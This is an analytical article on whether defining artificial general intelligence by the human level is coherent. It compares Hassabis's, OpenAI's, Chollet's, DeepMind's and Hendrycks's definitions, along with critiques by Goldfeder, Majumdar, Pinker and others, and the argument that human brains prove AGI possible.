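# Defining artificial general intelligence by the human level, and whether the definition is coherent

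## What a human-level definition of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose abilities match a person's across a wide range of cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language. People dispute both this definition and whether any existing system meets it. Defenders of the definition think it is natural to use people as the standard, since they are the only clear example of general intelligence we know of. Critics doubt that "human level" defines a standard at all.

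People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could only play chess. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It has done this for about two hundred million proteins, but it cannot draft a letter. Each program beats any person at its own task, but neither is a candidate for AGI, because generality depends on how many kinds of task a system can handle. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to classify. A single model can draft a letter, translate it and check the sums in it, so "narrow" no longer fits. The disagreement is now about how wide a range of tasks a system must handle, and how reliably, to count as general.

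The idea of measuring machines against people predates the term "artificial general intelligence". In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test used human performance as the standard, so Turing did not have to define intelligence. Early researchers expected quick success (Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do), and when it did not come, most of the field turned to specific problems such as speech recognition. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 while discussing the implications of fully automated military production and operations. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, the latter a future co-founder of DeepMind, brought it back into use around 2002.

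### Hassabis's definition

Another of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, has given the clearest example of a human-level definition. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold and is now chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. His fullest account of his view is in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), where he is interviewed by James Manyika, who oversees research at Google. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He uses the human mind as his reference point because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" that general intelligence is possible. He also expects any candidate to show "consistency across the board", enough to cover the whole range of human abilities.

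Hassabis means "all" literally. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, an interview at Davos in January 2026, Kantrowitz told him that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considers AGI an under-defined term and thinks the field should turn its attention to superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed sharply. He said his definition covers the highest human creativity, such as producing a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or founding a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. By contrast, he said, AlphaFold only solved a problem that biologists had already posed, and present systems produce pastiche. His definition also includes physical intelligence, for which he gave elite athletes as the example.

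Kantrowitz objected that a system with all those abilities would be superintelligent. Hassabis replied that individual people have done each of these things, so the human brain is capable of them, and that superintelligence would mean doing something no brain can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. His reply holds for each ability alone but not for the combination, since no one has matched both Einstein in physics and Mozart in opera. A machine that could do everything on Hassabis's list would surpass every person who has ever lived, even if each of its abilities had already appeared in some person.

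Hassabis can also be read more mildly. In the same interview he says that "general" means general learning, the ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain, and in the conversation with Manyika he attributes the brain's generality to its potential to learn almost anything. On this reading a person counts as general because she could have become a physicist or a composer, even if she became only one of them. Einstein and Mozart then serve as evidence of what the brain's design can achieve. A tester should measure skills if AGI means having every ability, but learning if it means being able to acquire any ability. On the second definition, a model that stops changing once its developers release it has a serious problem whatever its scores. Hassabis complains that developers train today's models, freeze them and then ship them. He wants systems whose experience changes the model itself, which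 goes further than giving the model access to a user's data during a conversation. But he also tells Manyika that nobody will know for sure that a system is fully general until it can do everything the brain can, so his words support both readings.

Hassabis has kept the wording of his definition of AGI while shortening his forecast. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that Hassabis, Legg and Manyika opened a platform for essays on AGI in September 2026 and again defined it by all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In an October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Mint attributes the same definition to Hassabis and reports that he expects AGI in two to three years, down from the five to ten he had given at Davos. If he is applying the same standard, his estimate of the technology has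 changed.

### Three senses of consistency

The word "consistent" covers at least three properties, which discussions of AGI often run together.

Logical consistency means holding beliefs that can all be true together. A man is logically inconsistent if he believes that all his cousins live in Canada, that Ruth is his cousin, and that Ruth lives in Leeds, even if he never considers the three beliefs together.

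Repeatability means doing a task equally well when it is repeated or reworded. A shop assistant lacks it if she correctly takes 15 per cent off £80 in the morning but gives a wrong answer in the afternoon, when a customer asks how much the same discount would save him.

Evenness means that performance in no domain falls far below the rest. An accountant who files a company's tax return without mistakes but cannot split a restaurant bill is uneven, or "jagged" in current jargon.

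A person can easily have some of these properties without the others. A pupil who gets every long division wrong by the same faulty method gives perfectly repeatable answers. If she is good at the rest of mathematics, her ability is also uneven, and she need not hold any contradictory beliefs.

Hassabis mainly uses consistency to mean even performance across tasks, and also to mean repeatability, neither of which concerns contradictory beliefs. Das's *Modern systems good but inconsistent* reports that, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named inconsistency across tasks as a major flaw of current systems, which win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, but make mistakes in elementary mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Artificial general intelligence may be just 5 to 7 years away* quotes him from the same event as saying that systems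 are very poor at some things, "including sometimes the same thing" at which they excel, and that the elementary mistakes appear when someone poses the question a certain way.

His favourite example could illustrate either property. A model is uneven if it fails easy problems as a class while solving hard ones, and its performance is not repeatable if it fails an easy problem in one wording but solves it in another. One wrong answer cannot distinguish the two, so a tester would have to give the model many easy problems, each several times in different words.

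Das also records Hassabis's answer to whether people are jagged too: "Humans are not jagged in that way." An expert, he said, will not make a mistake on a trivial problem and will always find a way to work through it. This claim only compares an expert's easy problems with her hard ones within a single field. Across fields, people's abilities are uneven, and a fine mathematician may be unable to play a note on the violin. Whether experts really never make mistakes on easy problems is an empirical question. Hassabis's examples about machines describe the systems of early 2026, though the institute's directors still wrote in September that current systems fail at some basic tasks, and that they expected those gaps to close soon.

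### What a definition has to fix

A definition of AGI has to specify a comparator (the person or group that the system must match), a range of tasks, a pass mark, and limits on time and tools. Without these, "as intelligent as a human" means little, just as "as fast as a human" means little unless we know which human, over what distance, by what margin, and whether bicycles are allowed.

Hassabis has used more than one human comparator for AGI. At the All-In Summit in September 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he responded to OpenAI's recent description of GPT-5 as having PhD-level intelligence. He objected that real general intelligence would mean "performing across the board at the PhD level" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says calling AI PhD Intelligences is ‘Nonsense’*), which makes the comparator a trained expert in each field. In Davos in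 January 2026, he compared AGI to Einstein and Mozart instead. Many people earn doctorates, but very few of them found a new branch of physics, so a system could meet the September standard and remain far from the January one.

Human-level definitions differ in the range of tasks they cover. Google (2025), introducing a DeepMind paper on safety, described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", whereas Hassabis says all. A system that matched or exceeded humans at everything except, say, learning a new board game would meet Google's definition but not his. Definitions also differ on whether physical skill counts. Hassabis included it, and therefore robotics, at Davos, but the phrase "cognitive capabilities" on its own would exclude it.

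Hassabis proposes a thought experiment rather than a score as the pass mark. He suggests to Manyika that a system be trained only on what people knew by 1910, to see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) calls this the Einstein Test and gives the cutoff as 1911. Hassabis wants several inventions of this order, such as a conjecture that mathematicians find deeply meaningful or a game as elegant as Go, before he would treat a system as a candidate for AGI. He then wants an exhaustive search for flaws of the kind that ordinary users can still easily find in language models.

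He requires both a peak achievement and a minimum level across all abilities, and both requirements are hard to apply. Almost every physicist alive in 1910 would have failed the Einstein Test, so it is a strange measure of "human level" unless the comparison is with the very best humans. Judges would also have to agree on what counts as elegant or meaningful. He doesn't say when testers should stop searching for flaws, and testers who find none in the first month may still find one in the second.

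Most definitions give the least attention to time and tools, though these can decide the result. Hassabis compares the brain to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm given endless time and memory, and infers that a brain could in theory learn anything computable. He adds that every real system is finite and must specialise to some degree, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, roughly the result that no single method does best on every possible problem. A fair comparison therefore needs set limits on time and resources. A system that spends an afternoon on a problem is a different candidate from one that runs ten thousand copies of itself for five years, and Hassabis does not say which he means.

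His remarks on tools are in tension. He presents telescopes and computers to Manyika as products of the brain's generality, and says that the tools people build extend what they can learn. But he describes plugging weather satellites into a brain to Kantrowitz as beyond human. Perhaps the direct connection makes the difference, but weather forecasters already read satellite data off a screen. A human-level definition therefore has to specify whether the person and the machine can each use such tools.

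### Three tests of a coherent definition

A definition is coherent if it contains no contradiction, it determines which systems qualify, and some possible system could meet it. A definition can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another.

The most basic requirement is that a definition not contradict itself. "The largest whole number" fails this requirement, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. A definition of AGI would fail it if it required a system to make mistakes as often as a person does and also never to be wrong. People make simple errors in school mathematics, so Hassabis comes close to this contradiction when he says that a true AGI should not be able to make them. His claim is consistent if "human level" is a minimum, since a system may then be more reliable than a person and still qualify, but not if it means a close match to people, including their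 faults.

Definiteness is a matter of degree. "A tall building" leaves more room for argument than "a building over 150 metres", but people use the phrase without difficulty because most buildings are clearly tall or clearly not. Vagueness does harm when the cases people care about are unclear. Suppose two researchers agree on every fact about a system, including its score on each task, but disagree about whether it is AGI. If both are applying the same definition correctly, the definition is not definite enough for that system. Each of the four decisions left open (comparator, range, pass mark, limits) can cause such a disagreement.

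The definition must also be possible to meet, because a description can be free of contradiction and still describe nothing that anyone could build. Hassabis tells Manyika that Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions. A program that examined every one of them before choosing a move is logically possible, but no physical computer could finish running it. Defenders of human-level AGI say that their target avoids this problem because human brains already exist. The strength of that argument depends on whether AGI is compared with one person or with the best of everyone combined.

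Human-level definitions set a much lower standard than the idealised reasoner, an imagined system that asserts every truth, asserts nothing false and never needs to revise its beliefs. People are ignorant of most things and change their minds about many others, so a system could equal the best of them and still fall far short of that ideal. Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal proof may mean that no machine can reach it.

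## The main definitions compared

Researchers who define AGI by the human level still disagree about which people set the standard, which tasks count and how well a system must perform. Five influential definitions published between 2005 and 2025 show how much the answers vary.

### Five wordings

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024, *Unsocial Intelligence*). Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He included manual jobs, listing housekeeping cleaner on a lecture slide alongside receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. No individual could pass, because nobody can do every job, so the test compares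 machines with the whole workforce.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because machines must do better than people, not just acceptably, but looser because "most" replaces "all". It is also unclear how to measure "most". If machines outperformed people in occupations that employ 60 per cent of workers but earn 40 per cent of all wages, they would meet the definition by number of workers but not by pay. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a much looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

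In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at all. He points out that a person who plays chess well must have learned to, so her skill is evidence that she could learn other things. A chess program's skill is not evidence of this, because its developers may have supplied it, either by writing their own knowledge of the game into the program or by training it on so many examples that it rarely meets anything new. His extreme case is a program that stores a huge number of situations with a suitable action for each, and responds to a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. Given enough data, it could play any video game well while understanding almost nothing.

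Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. A tester has to account for what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were from that experience. To compare a machine fairly with people, the tester should give it about the same starting knowledge that people are born with, such as a sense of objects, small numbers and other agents' goals. Chollet uses "general" AI to mean a system whose generality is comparable to a person's.

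Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), returned to defining AGI by performance, but divided it into levels. They rate a system on how well it does each task compared with people, and on how many tasks it does that well. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the upper levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Below these is "Emerging", which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

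Morris and colleagues put the language models of 2023 at the Emerging level. Aguilera Briones (2026) writes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent level. The performance scale is finer than the generality scale, which has only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five degrees of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adopts Morris and colleagues' levels but adds that an AGI should be able to learn new skills.

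*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed wording. It calls a system an AGI if it can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes 10 per cent to a total score, and only 100 per cent counts as AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its levels, also starts from a list of human mental abilities for an AGI to match.

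| Definition | Comparator | Range | Pass mark | Perform or learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test (Nilsson, 2005) | The people who now do each job | Paid jobs, including manual ones | Acceptable work | Perform |
| Charter (OpenAI, 2018) | "Humans", not specified further | Economically valuable work | Better than humans at most of it | Perform |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet, 2019) | People, with similar starting knowledge | Tasks within human reach | Learns new skills as efficiently as people do | Learn |
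| Levels of AGI, "Competent" (Morris and colleagues, 2023) | Skilled adults | Most non-physical tasks | 50th percentile | Mainly perform |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) | One well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains, no physical skills | 100 per cent | Perform, with learning as one domain |

The last column makes the biggest difference. A model that could do every existing job, but could learn nothing new after its release, would pass Nilsson's test and fail Chollet's. It would also fail the test of Hendrycks and colleagues, who count storing new memories as one of their ten domains. They require 100 per cent, so failing one domain rules a system out. The equal weights affect how close to AGI a system appears to be, but not whether it qualifies.

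Requiring every domain also raises the question of whom the AI is being compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues say they mean abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. But each ability can be common while the full set is rare. If 90 per cent of well-educated adults passed each of the ten domains, and the results were independent, only about 35 per cent would pass all ten (0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share would be higher, but a well-educated person who is deaf or has a poor memory could still score below 100 per cent.

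None of these definitions requires an AGI's beliefs to be consistent with one another. None requires equally good answers each time a question is repeated either, though testers could build this into their scoring. The psychologist Gary Marcus came closer in a 2022 definition, quoted in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which asked for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The only kind of consistency that some of the five definitions require is evenness, which they enforce through the pass mark.

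### One set of scores, four rules

Suppose a system scores at the 99th, 97th, 90th, 60th and 30th percentiles of adults in general on five tasks. Is it human-level?

The system's average percentile across the five tasks is 75.2, so it passes the rule "above the median on average". It also passes "90th percentile on most tasks", since it reaches that level on three of the five. It fails "above the median on every task" because it is at the 30th percentile on one task, and it fails "90th percentile on every task" because of that score and a 60 on another.

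People who apply these four rules can agree about everything the system does and still give different answers. Changing the number in a rule will not necessarily settle the matter. The system passes a rule that requires the 90th percentile on most tasks but fails one that requires only the 50th on every task, because "every" is a much harder condition than "most". A system can make up for its worst task with its best under a rule that uses an average, but not under one that covers every task, so the latter requires more even performance.

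The comparison group can change the result just as much. If the system's best task is reading chest X-rays, it might rank at the 99th percentile of all adults and still be worse than nearly every radiologist, because few adults can read X-rays at all. Morris and colleagues compare systems with skilled adults, so the system's best result could become its worst on their scale.

The verdict also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose the weakest task was "practical planning" and they now test travel, meals and budgets separately. If the system is at the 30th percentile on each, its seven results are 99, 97, 90, 60, 30, 30 and 30. The average falls to about 62, and the system no longer reaches the 90th percentile on most tasks, even though the system itself hasn't changed. "Most tasks" has a definite meaning only when we know what counts as one task and how much each matters.

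Aguilera Briones found the same kind of disagreement among published definitions. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against five families of definition and one position that rejects yes-or-no verdicts. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests and efficiency of learning did not, and the economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions himself, and no one else has yet checked whether they would score them the same way. But his scoring does not affect the central point, which is that performance, breadth of ability and speed of learning are different quantities, so a better measurement of one cannot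 settle a dispute about another.

### Feasible, consistent and assessable

Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, reported that AI researchers hotly dispute what the term means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, think that the existing definitions should go. One of the four is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. They ask that a definition meet three criteria:

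- It must be feasible, so that some system could meet it in theory.
- It must be internally consistent. In their explanation, a definition that claims to be general "must actually be general in a meaningful way".
- It must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

They apply these criteria to seven quotations and reject all of them. They find four "not consistent". Hendrycks and colleagues base theirs on a well-educated adult, Hassabis on the cognitive tasks that humans can do, Chollet on skill-acquisition efficiency, and OpenAI on economically valuable work. They find two "not feasible", one from Morris and colleagues and one from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence over all computable environments. They find the last, also OpenAI's wording, "not assessable".

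OpenAI's wording appears twice because Goldfeder and colleagues credit it to Morris and colleagues the first time. The two verdicts on it can both be right, since Goldfeder and colleagues explain that a definition may fail for several reasons and that they give only one. The credit to Morris and colleagues is a mistake, and they in fact reject definitions based on economic value alone, as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report.

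When Goldfeder and colleagues call these definitions "not consistent", they identify a fault in the name "AGI" rather than a contradiction in the definitions. A contradictory description, such as "the largest whole number", stays contradictory under any name. But if we call what Hendrycks and colleagues define "human-level AI" instead of AGI, the complaint that human cognition is not general no longer applies, although the definition still picks out exactly the same systems. The same is true of OpenAI's definition if we call it "workforce-level AI".

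Chollet says that human abilities are "general" only in a limited sense. His critics call this a contradiction in terms, but it would be one only if "general" meant "able to do anything", which it rarely does in ordinary English. A general store sells many kinds of goods, not every kind. Chollet's comparison of human intelligence with physical fitness shows how a system can be general over one range and specialised compared with a larger one. Our bodies evolved for a few environments and yet can climb mountains and play basketball, which makes them general compared with what they evolved for, though they would not survive long on Venus.

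Goldfeder and colleagues expect the reply that this is only semantics. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that humans are general has led people to pursue the overly narrow goal of copying humans. This may be good advice about what to build, since a company that calls its target "general" may well overlook useful tasks that no human can do. But it doesn't show that the human-level definition is incoherent, because a badly chosen goal can still be clear.

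Goldfeder and colleagues' feasibility objection is substantive, but it applies to some definitions better than others. They argue that a system with finite energy must spread it over all the tasks it learns, so with infinitely many tasks the share for each approaches zero. This is a problem for a definition that requires high performance on everything computable. Morris and colleagues require only human-level performance on most tasks in a human range, which is much less demanding. The argument also assumes that the system must learn each task separately. Someone who learns to read does not need a separate supply of energy for each book, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. They show that a generalist may perform worse than a specialist of the same size, but such a generalist could still meet a definition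 that requires only the level of a skilled adult.

The verdict of "not assessable" has more force against OpenAI's definition. Goldfeder and colleagues object that testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but testers could use a sample, as inspectors do with factory goods. The harder problem is that the list of economically valuable work depends on the economy, which the machines can change. People once earned a living by doing long calculations by hand. Machines now do these so cheaply that nobody would pay a person for them, and it is unclear whether such calculations still belong on the list. If work drops off the list when machines take it over, machines could keep improving without ever outperforming humans at most of what remains. If it stays on, someone has to choose which year's list to use. The definition would be much easier to apply if it named the year.

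### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim instead at Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

The proposal comes from their belief in specialisation. They say an AI that folds proteins should not also fold our laundry, because a system that concentrates on one of these tasks will usually do it better. They expect progress to come from systems that learn the structure of data without human labels, build internal models of how the world behaves, and combine specialised parts. An SAI must be able to become good at a task quickly when someone wants it done, but it need not be good at everything when it is released.

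This is close to Chollet's definition, as they acknowledge. Unlike him, they refuse to call the result general and reject human performance as the benchmark for progress. But their definition still mentions humans, so it too leaves open which humans a system must exceed. Their chess example suggests they mean the best ones. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a computer, so they presumably would not consider it enough to beat the average club player.

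SAI avoids the word "general", and so avoids the inconsistency that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions, but it does less well on their other two criteria. Taken literally, "any task humans can do" includes noughts and crosses, which a careful child can learn to play perfectly. No system can exceed perfect play, so no system could be an SAI unless exceeding humans includes doing the same thing faster or more cheaply. This is easy to fix, but the definition would have to specify what "exceed" covers.

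Measuring SAI is harder. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful, and they leave that to others, suggesting economic value and social agreement as possible criteria. "Speed" is also ambiguous. A system might learn chess in an hour by playing millions of games against itself on ten thousand processors, while a person needs years but only a few thousand games, so which of them learns faster depends on whether we count time or games. Chollet's worry about starting knowledge also applies, since a system whose developers have built in most of a skill will seem to learn the rest very quickly. The definition also sets no minimum speed, so a system that needed a thousand years to adapt to each task would still be capable of adapting. SAI is a reasonable goal for people who care most about learning, but it leaves open the same questions of comparator, range,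 pass mark and limits that Goldfeder and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Whether "human" names a standard

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" does not define anything a mathematician could use. Humans differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. There is no agreed list of tasks, no agreed way to combine a person's abilities into one result, and no fixed amount of time or computing power for the comparison. A claim that a system performs "at the level of a human" therefore has no clear reference point. Majumdar calls it a sociological comparison and says that it cannot serve as a definition. (He adds that humans are not general in any formal sense, which is a separate dispute.)

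Majumdar is right about the bare phrase, but his objection is much weaker against a definition that fills in the details, and his own paper shows how to do so. He calls a system an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and tools. Once these and the pass marks are fixed, the question of whether a system qualifies has a definite answer.

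Comparing a system to a population is also legitimate. "Taller than the average Dutchman" is such a comparison, and it is true or false of any person once we have settled whom to measure and when. Psychologists similarly give a test to a large sample of people and report later scores relative to that sample. A definition of AGI could name such a sample. "Well-educated adult" partly specifies one, but it doesn't specify which countries the adults come from, how much schooling they have had or whether they may use a calculator.

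The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more radically that descriptions of AGI tend to be either circular or magical. He considers it circular to call a machine smarter than people in every way, because this does not define "smarter", and magical to say that it could solve any problem, because this credits it with something like omniscience. He accepts that people who do well on one part of an intelligence test tend to do well on others, but he does not think this reveals a general ability that a machine could have.

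Pinker thinks of intelligence as using information to reach a goal in some environment. A basketball player who misses on purpose is playing stupidly if he wants to win and cleverly if someone has paid him to lose. The same behaviour can be intelligent or not depending on the goal, so Pinker concludes there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are goals and environments.

This is a good criticism of OpenAI's looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't explain "smarter". It is much weaker against the definitions in the table. The decathlon combines ten events into one score, and we can say who won without believing in a single faculty of general athletics. In the same way, Hendrycks and colleagues can list ten domains and say what a system must do in each. If Pinker is right, no single mechanism lies behind all ten, and engineers may have to build several. That would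 matter a great deal for how to make an AGI, but the definition would still have meaning because it describes what the system can do, regardless of how.

### The values in a definition

Anyone who defines AGI has to decide which tasks to include. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that facts about machines cannot settle this choice. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, as health and well-being do. When we call someone intelligent, we describe how she behaves and also judge that behaving that way is good.

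The clearest example is OpenAI's "economically valuable work". A nurse who looks after an old man for a wage is doing economically valuable work, but his daughter, who does the same things unpaid, may not be, depending on how we understand the phrase. Morris and colleagues want to include things that people value for other reasons, even though these are harder to measure. But they exclude physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that the paper gives no reason for this, since physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. The human standard therefore includes Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner under OpenAI's definition but not under Morris and colleagues' definition.

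Other choices are less obvious. Most definitions compare a machine with one person, although people solve many of their hardest problems in groups. Most also treat intelligence as skill in reaching a goal and ignore the ability to judge whether the goal is worth having, so a machine that brilliantly carried out a foolish plan could count as highly intelligent. Someone who thinks wisdom is part of intelligence would disagree, even if the machine scored higher on the same tests.

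Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make these choices openly, and want more people than the staff of AI companies to have a say, but they do not regard the choices themselves as mistakes. Their argument is strong evidence that there is no neutral definition of AGI, but not that the definitions are incoherent. Similarly, a government that sets the poverty line at 60 per cent of median income has made a choice about how much hardship is acceptable. People may argue for 50 or 70 per cent, but once the government has chosen a figure and a way of counting income, it is clear which households fall below the line.

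Aguilera Briones draws a practical conclusion from similar premises. He compares intelligence with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art or democracy. Competent people keep disagreeing about these concepts because they use the words to express approval as well as to describe. Aguilera Briones does not claim that intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions, but he predicts that more evidence about what machines can do will not end the argument over AGI. He therefore wants institutions to ask who wrote a definition, what that party stands to gain, and who may revise it. A company whose income depends on whether it has reached AGI could propose a coherent definition and still be the wrong judge of whether its system meets it.

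### The reply from vagueness

Defenders of the human-level definition can admit that it is vague but deny that this is a serious fault. People use "tall" without much trouble although it has no exact cut-off, because the comparison is usually clear from context. A man who is tall for a jockey may be short for a basketball player. Chollet makes the same point about fitness, which he calls an informal yet useful concept even though no single measurement captures it.

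Fitness is a better comparison for AGI than height, because height has only one dimension. People who disagree about whether a man is tall can still agree on who is taller than he is, but they may not agree on who is fitter. A marathon runner and a weightlifter are each fitter in some respect, and there may be no answer to which is fitter overall. Similarly, two AI systems can each be ahead on different tasks, and which one is closer to human level then depends on how much weight we give to each task.

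Even so, some cases are clear. A system at the 95th percentile on all five tasks in the earlier example would pass all four rules. A chess program at the 99th percentile on one task and the 1st on the other four would average 20.6 and fail all four rules. When every reasonable way of making a vague word precise gives the same answer, we can use the word without choosing one. We can say the chess program is not an AGI without agreeing on a definition, just as we can say someone who cannot climb a flight of stairs is unfit without deciding whether to measure fitness by running or weightlifting.

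The reply works less well for uneven systems, which are the ones people now argue about. The system at 99, 97, 90, 60 and 30 passes two rules and fails two, and all four are reasonable readings of "human-level". The question "Is it AGI?" therefore has no answer until someone says which rule they mean. This may not matter in conversation, where people can say what the system does well and badly, but it does matter if a law or a contract depends on the answer.

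The usual remedy is to replace the vague word with a more precise one for a particular purpose, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. For example, "drunk" is vague, so many countries set a legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, and a driver just below it may be more dangerous than another just above it, but the police can apply it. Someone writing a contract about AGI could likewise name the tasks, the comparison group, the score and the time allowed. An economist interested in jobs and a psychologist interested in learning might each choose a different version without claiming that theirs was the only correct meaning of the term.

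## The argument that human intelligence shows AGI is possible

People who define AGI by the human level have a short answer to anyone who doubts that a system could reach it, which is that people already have. Hassabis has this in mind when he calls the brain an existence proof. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. The human brain produces that intelligence by physical processes.
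3. Whatever a physical system does, a machine could also do, in the respects that matter for intelligence.
4. So a machine with general intelligence is possible in principle.

If brains have the abilities that the human-level definition lists, the list contains no contradiction, and if a machine could have them too, the definition does not require anything impossible. But the argument does not make the definition more precise, because the existence of brains does not determine whose brain a machine should be compared with or where to set the pass mark.

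The argument also works only if "general intelligence" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means the range of abilities that people have, the first premise is true by definition, and the conclusion is that a machine could have that range. If it means the ability to learn anything, the first premise needs an argument, since some critics deny that humans are general in that sense. A defender may choose either meaning, but cannot use the first to defend the premise and the second to describe the machine.

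### Deutsch's and Chalmers's versions

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computation, argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal (Oxford Martin School 2012, shortened from an essay for Aeon). With the right program, a general-purpose computer can imitate whatever the laws of physics require an object to do, in as much detail as we like, "provided it is given enough time and memory". A brain is a physical object, so some program can imitate it, and Deutsch infers that the program would have the brain's abilities.

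The Conscious Entities blog post *Why no AGI?* (2015) agrees with the conclusion but reaches it with the simpler argument that if the brain produces general intelligence, a machine should be able to as well. This argument proves less than Deutsch's because it leaves open what kind of machine we would need. The machine might have to resemble a brain closely or even contain living cells. Deutsch concludes that an ordinary computer would be enough, which requires the stronger premise that computers can imitate every physical process. He says he proved this premise in the 1980s.

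The philosopher David Chalmers gives two more versions of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010), where he defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. In his emulation argument, he reasons that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate it, and that if we do, there will be AI. By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart or a liver do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior.

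His other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Chalmers concludes from each argument that AI will exist "before long", meaning within centuries, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it. This is a prediction, so it needs more support than the claim that AI is possible.

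Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a piece for IEET that Chalmers refused to say what "AI" meant. The published paper does define it, but the definition assumes that we can rank any two systems by intelligence. Chalmers admits that this assumption is doubtful and shows that his argument can instead compare systems on particular abilities, such as programming. The existence argument can also refer to particular abilities, so Pinker's doubts about a single general intelligence don't refute it.

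### Objections to the premises

Someone who believes that a non-physical mind steers the brain will reject the second premise. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for the strong form in which non-physical processes change what the brain does. He does not consider the matter entirely settled, but he adds that even if such processes exist, we might be able to imitate them or create them artificially.

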